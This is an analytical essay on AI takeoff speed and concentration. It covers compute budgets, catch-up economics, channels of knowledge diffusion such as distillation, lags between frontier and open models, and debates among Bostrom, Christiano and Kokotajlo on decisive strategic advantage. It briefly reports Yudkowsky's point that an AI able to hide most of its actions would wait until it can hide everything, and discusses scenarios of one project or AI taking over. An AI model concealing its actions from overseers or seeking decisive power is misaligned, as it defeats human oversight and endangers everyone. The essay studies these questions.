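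The developers that rent compute are making similar commitments. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that it also wants to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

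A single experiment at full size costs much less than that. Poleg, a technology and business writer, finds from Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. OpenAI could pay for about fifty runs if each costs $500 million and it spends half of its 2026 compute budget on research, the same share as in 2025, while a university group with $1 million could pay for none. At a thousandth of full size, a test costs $500,000, so the university group could run two and OpenAI about 50,000.

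Whether small experiments predict large ones therefore affects how widely AI self-improvement is shared, as well as how fast it happens. If they do, thousands of groups can make useful discoveries, even though each makes few. If only tests near the frontier are informative, the number of participants is close to the number of companies in the table above.

### Slow progress, few laboratories

In March 2026, Lambert argued that takeoff would be slow, with two or perhaps three laboratories in the lead. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction uses up more and more of what AI adds. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

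One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. Another is that extra agents soon stop helping. A researcher can get a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and the agents tend to propose similar solutions. He argues that progress is ultimately limited by the judgement of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

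Lambert also thinks internal politics will slow progress. The improvements AI makes on its own typically use less than $1 million of resources a day. He doubts that a company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars of compute from start to finish, because its leaders have to choose between projects and need chips for paying customers.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October is consistent with this, since Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress and the doubling could be the last big gain before friction slows progress. But the finding is harder to reconcile with his claim that progress will look roughly linear, especially if METR is right that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

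He says less about why the number of laboratories should shrink, noting only that the leaders have the resources to build the next models. It could happen if the leaders' compute grows faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's was growing about threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's pace, their combined share would double about every two and a half years and reach 80% within five years.

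At that point their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's chip supply, and progress would probably slow. The same trend would then produce Lambert's combination of concentration and slower progress. Epoch AI presents this only as an illustration, and the two companies may well run out of money or customers first. But the price of renting AI chips already rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which made experiments less affordable for small developers. Epoch AI thinks demand from these two companies is the most likely cause.

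### Can small developers catch up?

However, training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. Someone with $1,000 in 2021 could do what would have cost about $200,000 in 2017.

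Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread to everyone, because the leader has something better by the time followers catch up to what it had. The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by spending more on it. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model may bring its user most of the rewards.

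They also describe how leaders get more than an equal share of the efficiency gains. Large companies hire many of the people who find better algorithms, and these companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If AI becomes good at improving chips and algorithms, the leaders will also have the best AI for that work.

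In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that small developers will nevertheless catch up, because extra compute brings diminishing improvements. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts with $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 every year. For both, the computation a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold.

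Their model uses this scaling law for text-prediction loss:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

*C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. Because the exponent is so small, halving the rest takes almost 90 times as much compute. The next table shows the formula's results for both developers, who start with 10^20 calculations each.

| Years | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference | Ratio |
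|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer but has a fairly small advantage in loss. In the last row, the leader's training run costs about as much as the world economy produces in a year. A real leader would have to slow down before then, which would help the meek developer.

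But the ratio keeps growing, and for some purposes it matters more than the difference. Suppose a task takes many steps and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the avoidable loss, then after ten years the leader's model can complete tasks about seven times as long with the same chance of success.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, prove that the gap between cheap and expensive models always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. The gap usually lasts if the measure has no limit, such as the length of tasks. In their example, one software engineer checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough, just as any cheap phone is now good enough to beat people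 at chess. Another engineer wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always prefer the more expensive model.

There is little evidence on which pattern prevails. Gundlach and colleagues found that models with a low price per word had moved closer to the best models on a standard test. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since they assume every model learns to predict the same human text.

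The argument works best for abilities that only have to reach a fixed level, including some dangerous ones. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a cheap model will probably reach it eventually, however far ahead the leader is. The argument works less well for self-improvement, because AI research has no perfect score and a model that can finish longer projects can do research that cheaper models cannot. The leader could therefore keep its advantage in AI research, which matters most for takeoff, even while ordinary users notice less and less difference between models.

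To catch up, small developers also need the same algorithms as the leader. With only the cheaper chips, the meek developer's effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, and the difference in loss after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09.

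## How fast does one developer's knowledge reach the others?

Small developers can keep up only if the leader's methods reach them, and step 5 claims that they soon do. Knowledge can pass from one AI company to another in six main ways:

| Channel | How it works | What it carries well | What it tends to leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers describe a method or release their code | Ideas short enough to write down | Whatever the company prefers not to print |
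| Staff moves | A rival hires someone who did the work | Practical skill and memories of what failed | Projects that person never worked on |
| Studying a product | Rivals use it, test it and work backwards | What the product can do, and hints about how | The process that made it |
| Distillation | A rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them | Skills that show in the answers | The original training method |
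| Theft | Someone copies files without permission | Exact copies of code or of a finished model | The experience needed to build the next one |
| Rediscovery | A rival finds the same thing by itself | Knowledge that never got out | Nothing, but the rival pays the full cost |

Staff moves are an important way for knowledge to spread between AI developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and courts in California, where both companies have their headquarters, don't enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. In one well-documented case of theft, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

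AI is making it cheaper to reverse-engineer products. For example, a security fix reveals the flaw it repairs to anyone who can read the code closely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release.

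Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. Epoch AI notes that large companies keep up with the academic literature, can copy open models and often hire researchers from other labs. A leak narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader gains from its followers.

### How long did industrial secrets last?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned about their plans and products. Rivals usually knew of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. A firm can't be sure what its rivals know, so these figures are rough.

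Finding out what a rival has made is easier than copying it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the cost and time of developing 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms with the cost and time of legally copying them. It measured time from the first applied research to the first sale. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitators needed about 65% of the original cost and 70% of the original time.

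The cost ratio varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing, and for one in seven, it cost at least as much. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the innovator in such cases often had know-how from long, specialised experience, which patents don't reveal. For two products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose a secret.

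Together, the two studies show why hearing about a project early helps an imitator. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and an imitator needs 70% of that time, or about 25 months. If the imitator hears about the project after 18 months and starts at once, it finishes about seven months behind. If it starts only when the product goes on sale, it finishes about 25 months behind.

Firms also have to do research to copy other firms. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed about 650 research managers, who rated independent research as the most effective way to learn about rivals' technology, ahead of reading patents and talking to the rival's employees. Mansfield found that firms that spend more on research tend to adopt other firms' technology sooner.

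AI companies seem to be in the same position. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, although they can learn from stronger rivals. A shortage of experiments therefore slows copying as well as invention. This makes steps 3 and 5 harder to combine, because the more a discovery depends on slow experiments, the longer rivals may need to reproduce it.

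### The laser that nobody built from a paper

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Published articles described the design, but in *The TEA Set* (1974) Collins reported that nobody in his study had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even direct contact did not guarantee success.

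One reason is that the builders knew more than they realised. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. At first nobody understood that its length mattered, so nobody could have mentioned it in an article. People who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without noticing.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but cannot fully put into words. AI research has plenty of it. The central formula of the Transformer fits on one line, and a programmer who reads it can try it the same afternoon. It is harder to write down which documents to remove from the training data, when to stop a run that is becoming unstable, or which small experiments to trust. Mistakes in these decisions also take longer to discover than a wrong formula, which usually fails at once, because a poor choice of data may show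 up only after an expensive run.

Published work seems to spread faster. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to pass between firms. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear only after someone has used an idea and written about it, which helps explain why these delays are longer than those in Mansfield's survey.

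However, Collins's lasers are an imperfect guide to AI, because a company's training method is largely a set of files. Anyone who gets the complete code also gets the equivalent of the short lead, whether or not they know that it matters. As AI agents take over more experiments, they also leave written records of details that researchers used to keep partly in their heads. This probably makes theft more damaging and makes hiring a rival's staff less informative, since a person who leaves will remember only a small part of what thousands of agents tried.

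### How far behind are the followers?

AI developers catch up much faster than Mansfield's firms did. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a lag of between four and 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026.

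The estimated lag between a leader and a follower depends on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that models come out at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. One can measure the lag from the model just above, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through both. Epoch AI treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better. If it had required a higher score from the open model, its estimated lag would have been six months instead of four.

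The capability gap also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent measurement on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released it in November, the lag was 64 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

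Open models are further behind on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open models matched closed models that were six to seven months older. AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Who is behind | Period | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Source |
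|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter count | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
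| Best American open-weight model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |

The true lags are probably longer. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private ones. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may instead arise because some companies that host open models run them badly.

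It is also unclear whether followers are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras, each of which began when a closed model introduced a major advance. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, eight and a half to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and five to six to match the first reliable agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but they have only three data points and chose the eras and benchmarks themselves. The average lag measured by Epoch AI also rose slightly over part of the same period.

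Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But strong general scores don't prove that the model matches them at hacking. Barry's figure from October is also still within Amodei's range.

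The leading developers hardly lag behind one another. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026. A month earlier, Epoch AI ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1, just behind the two models tied for first.

Models with equal total scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record 170 in mathematics for the earlier GPT-6 Astra but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Companies with similar budgets could also stay level by using well-known basic methods, without learning much from each other's recent work. The near tie is therefore good evidence that several actors are in front today, but much weaker evidence that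 their secrets leak.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is the most disputed channel. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Collecting the reasoning steps as well is especially useful, because the developer's model can learn from them how to reach an answer.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The student model's size matters more. On a mathematics test where R1 scored 80%, a student of similar working size scored 73% and one about 25 times smaller scored 29%.

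In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI's newer name) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024 that extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used grey-market intermediaries to get around regional blocks and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. The agencies consider distillation a legitimate technique in general, but call these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

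Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

The volume of requests doesn't measure how much the companies' models improved. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could make training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute but not close it. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. A model typically needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task, and a developer has to organise that training for itself.

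Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the Claude model it matched, while Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months. Moonshot must therefore have done much of the work before it could see any of Fable 5.1's answers. It could have distilled earlier models, or used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stage of training, but it needed a strong model of its own to start from. Calling distillation "one factor among several" fits this timing better than calling it "the main reason", though the agencies may have evidence that they can't publish.

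### What a released model doesn't reveal

A finished model shows rivals what is possible, and that knowledge alone can help them. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

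But a model reflects only the choices its developer kept. Users can't see the data mixtures that made it worse or the training runs that collapsed, and published papers usually leave these out too. DeepSeek's report on R1 was unusual in including a short section on two methods that had not worked.

Knowing about such failures reduces the number of tests a developer needs to find further improvements. Suppose there are 3,000 plausible ideas for improving a model, and 30 of them work. The leader tests 1,000, finds ten that work and publishes those ten. It has 2,000 ideas left, 20 of which work, so it needs about 100 tests for each further success. A follower who reads the publication learns the ten improvements but not which 990 ideas failed. It therefore has 2,990 ideas left to choose from and needs about 150 tests for each further success.

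If the leader tests another 1,000 ideas and again publishes only the ones that work, it still needs about 100 tests per success, while the follower needs about 300. So the follower can fall further behind in finding new methods even if it has every published one.

The advantage may be smaller in practice, because new chips and methods keep producing untested ideas, and an idea that failed on an old model may work on a new one. But the AI models that Wang and colleagues tested could use records of old experiments to judge ideas they had not seen, which may make the advantage larger.

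### Closing the channels

A developer can keep rivals from distilling or studying its best model by not releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Safety testing accounts for part of such a delay, but rivals still can't learn from the model in the meantime.

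Measured lags run from one release to another, so they leave out any time a developer holds back a finished model. If Anthropic had also held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, Moonshot would have been 178 days behind at release rather than the measured 64. Raschka and Epoch AI warn that laboratories may have stronger models than the public can see.

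Companies also keep quiet about how they do research. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the basis of the redactions. The head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland replied in a letter of 4 December 2026 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

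Any company has commercial reasons to call its information sensitive. But if Anthropic is right that its information is sensitive, these redactions count against the strongest version of step 5, because information about its research can speed up a rival only if the rival doesn't already have it. Anthropic also evidently thinks its rivals could use what they learn.

Some developers behind the leaders are also becoming less open. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered over whether to keep publishing its models. If the best open developers stop publishing, small companies and universities lose their easiest way to catch up, even if as much knowledge leaks from the leaders as before.

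### Finding the same thing twice

Secrecy can't prevent independent rediscovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997, but three MIT researchers found essentially the same one in 1977 and published it. It became known as RSA.

AI companies may now be rediscovering each other's results much sooner. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Both were testing unreleased models at the time, so neither could have learned to do this by studying a product the other had released.

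This is suggestive, but the companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. Cryptography is also an obvious area to try with a model that has become very good at mathematics. Two companies are more likely to make the same discovery there than to find the same odd detail of how to prepare training data, which a company might find only because it happened to run the right experiment.

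The number of rivals matters too, because a secret stops being exclusive once one rival finds it, which can be long before they all do. Suppose four companies are each looking for an improvement that the leader has kept secret. Each would need two years on average, and each has the same chance of finding it in any given month. On average, the first finds it after six months and the last after more than four years.

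Rediscovery is also easier for companies that have enough compute to run a similar search. If finding an improvement takes a given number of experiments, a developer with a tenth of the compute needs about ten times as long. The leaders can probably rediscover each other's results within months, while the developers behind them depend much more on publication, open models and distillation, which the leaders can restrict.

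## Does slower progress keep the leader from pulling away?

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lead is now a gap of 7 points.

The same lead in time now means a larger gap in scores because progress has sped up. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A follower that stayed six months behind would have gone from about 4 points behind to about 7.5.

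So if leads stayed the same length, slower progress would mean smaller gaps, and experimental bottlenecks would help keep power shared. But a shortage of experiments can also lengthen or shorten leads.

### A small model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented. *D* is the gap in points between the leader and one follower. Spillovers let the follower close the gap at a rate *s*. The leader's better AI speeds up the leader's own research, which widens the gap at a rate *r*. Together,

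d*D*/d*t* = (*r* − *s*)*D*

Suppose *s* is 1 per year, so that spillovers alone would close 63% of the gap within a year. The gap then halves each year if *r* is 0.3, and grows by a factor of 2.7 each year if *r* is 2. AI counts towards *r* only if the follower can't use it, so a company that sells its best model to everyone has a lower *r* than one that keeps it for its own researchers.

The lead in months can shrink even while the gap in capability widens. Suppose both companies are on the same accelerating path, so that the pace of progress also grows at the rate *r*. The lead in months is the gap divided by the pace, so it shrinks at the rate *s*, whatever *r* is. With *r* at 2 and *s* at 1, a leader that starts six months and 7 points ahead is only 2.2 months ahead a year later. But progress is now about seven times faster, so the gap has grown to 19 points.

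In this model, progress accelerates by itself if *r* is above 0, but the gap grows only if *r* is above *s*. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen while followers are catching up.

It isn't clear that *r* is above 0 yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 9%, but it would take a 15% increase to offset ideas getting harder to find. At those rates, a company one point ahead of an otherwise identical rival would improve its algorithms about 6% more slowly. If algorithms supply half of the 14 points a year, the leader would gain about 0.4 fewer points a year for each point of its lead, so *r* would be −0.4. For *r* to reach 2 at the same pace, each point would have to raise productivity by about 44%. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the effect on productivity has been growing.

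### What if the leader can run more experiments?

A leader with more chips gains some extra points every year, however good its AI is. If *c* is the number of extra points, the equation becomes

d*D*/d*t* = (*r* − *s*)*D* + *c*

When *s* exceeds *r*, the gap settles at *c*/(*s* − *r*), which is about 7 points if *c* is 5, *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 1.

Five points a year is a plausible advantage. OpenAI had about three times as much compute as the fifth-largest developer at the end of 2025. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, a company that runs three times as many experiments produces 1.7 times as much research. If algorithms give the smaller company 7 points a year, they give the larger one about 12, or 5 more.

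Now suppose that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, not on research labour. The leader's better AI no longer speeds up its research, so *r* falls to 0. But three times the experiments now bring three times the algorithmic progress, so *c* rises to 14, and the gap settles at 14 points instead of 7. The table shows how a gap of 7 points changes in each case.

| Situation | *r* | *s* | *c* | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | In the long run |
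|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback, equal chips | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 52 | Grows without limit |
| Weak feedback, equal chips | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | Closes |
| Weak feedback, leader runs three times the experiments | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| The same, but only experiments count | 0 | 1 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Weak feedback, three times the experiments, more secrecy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 25 |

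A bottleneck prevents the runaway gap in the top row, but it can also leave the follower further behind than it would otherwise be. If ideas get harder to find, *r* falls below 0 and this effect is smaller. At −0.4, for example, the gap in the fourth row settles at 10 points. Secrecy has a larger effect in this example. Halving *s* reduces *s* − *r* from 0.7 to 0.2, which more than triples the long-run gap. The follower then closes the gap only slightly faster than the leader's feedback widens it.

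### Is takeoff longer than the lead?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. Katja Grace summarises this part of the book for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a lead of that size, a project would finish a takeoff lasting days before any other project started, but several projects would go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time.

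If takeoff lasts months or years, whether the leader pulls away depends on how sharply progress accelerates. Suppose the leader gains 5 points in the first three months of takeoff, 15 in the next three and 45 in the three after that. A follower on the same path but three months behind has gained 20 points when the leader has gained 65. The follower is 45 points behind even though its own takeoff started well before the leader's finished.

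The leading AI companies are now much closer together than the projects Bostrom had in mind. In Epoch AI's data, the lead changed five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic between September 2024 and June 2026. When Claude Fable 5 took first place that June, it was ahead by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, and the uncertainty in its score was several times larger than that lead. If the leaders are weeks apart, even a one-year takeoff would probably include more than one company. But the data cover only released models, so a company could have a larger lead with models it hasn't released.

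A longer takeoff also gives knowledge more time to spread. Suppose takeoff covers 60 points, *s* is 1, and *r* and *c* are both 0. If takeoff lasts one year, 37% of the original gap remains at the end. At 14 points a year, takeoff lasts more than four years, and about 1% remains. This is the best reason to think that many actors would share in slow progress.

Slower progress helps followers keep up to the extent that knowledge reaches them at a pace AI doesn't speed up. Some knowledge spreads when people change jobs, which takes about as long as ever, so a faster takeoff would leave less time for it. But followers with better AI can also rediscover methods and reverse-engineer products faster. The more knowledge spreads through rediscovery and reverse engineering, the less a slow takeoff helps followers.

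### Must one project outdo the whole world?

In a reply to Grace's summary, Christiano argued that a small group with a technological advantage will usually still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, so the rest of the world will overtake it. He added that the group will normally sell its technology before then, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world.

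That number has fallen a lot since 2014. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, so by the same arithmetic it would need a jump of a few hundredfold. This is still enormous, but no longer obviously out of reach if AI can do most kinds of work.

A reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave his billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company could become dominant another way, going from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if AI research suddenly turned out to be far more valuable than anyone had thought. This would have to take most of the world by surprise, and he considered it unlikely. It looks even less likely today, because large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

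In 2018 Christiano made a more general case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, people will build a slightly worse one that will already bring almost as much growth and military power. A company that then builds the better AI will face rivals that already have very powerful AI. Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains, which seems to count against a gradual takeoff. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making AI useful.

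Yudkowsky objected that a small technical difference can still have a huge effect. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, but it may act once it can hide everything. The builders of the first aeroplane had earlier prototypes, but these did not fly nearly as well.

Christiano's argument is convincing for most economic uses, where a slightly worse product earns slightly less. It is weaker for conflict, where a side that is slightly behind can lose everything.

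### Thirty years of technology in three

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. Ironclad steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If technology advances 10 times faster, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months does. Such leads are fairly common.

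No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, though Britain tried to stop its inventions from leaving the country. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could protect its advances better, because a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy and would need to keep them for a much shorter time. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

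Christiano replied that a company that hoards its inventions earns less than one that sells them, and then can't afford the computers and other inputs it needs. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies now do the same when they sell access to their models, so they lose less revenue by keeping secrets than Christiano's objection suggests. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead far enough to win a war easily, but he didn't expect a company to do so.

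The ironclads also show that production matters. France launched the first ocean-going one in 1859, but Britain, with its larger shipbuilding industry, launched a bigger one the next year, so France had little time to use its lead.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that speed up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of each car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that blows on both, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks.

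With these shares, if the pace of progress rises tenfold, the gap in ideas grows by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. At the new pace, a three-year lead shrinks to about four and a half months. That lead equals less than four years of progress at the old pace, far below the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought decisive.

The correction is less reassuring if one company does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo suggests that a 30% share at the beginning of a takeoff of several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. For example, if takeoff brings a century's worth of progress and one company produces 30% of it, that company ends up with 30 years' worth of ideas that nobody else has, provided it keeps them all secret and no rival rediscovers any. That seems unlikely to last several years while other companies run similar experiments, but a company that can pay for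 far more experiments than its rivals has a better chance.

### When is a small gap enough?

In the gap model, a 7-point gap is half as serious as a 14-point gap, but some abilities matter only above a threshold. If disabling an air-defence network takes ten separate steps and an attacker can do only nine, the network still works. A side that crosses such a threshold a few weeks before its rival could win even if the gap is about to close.

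A reader commenting on Grace's summary gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered a large empire in the Americas with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that epidemics, hostages and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and might win by advising one side in a human war. In his later review, he adds that a company would not have to fight a government to take it over if it could gain control through lobbying and activism.

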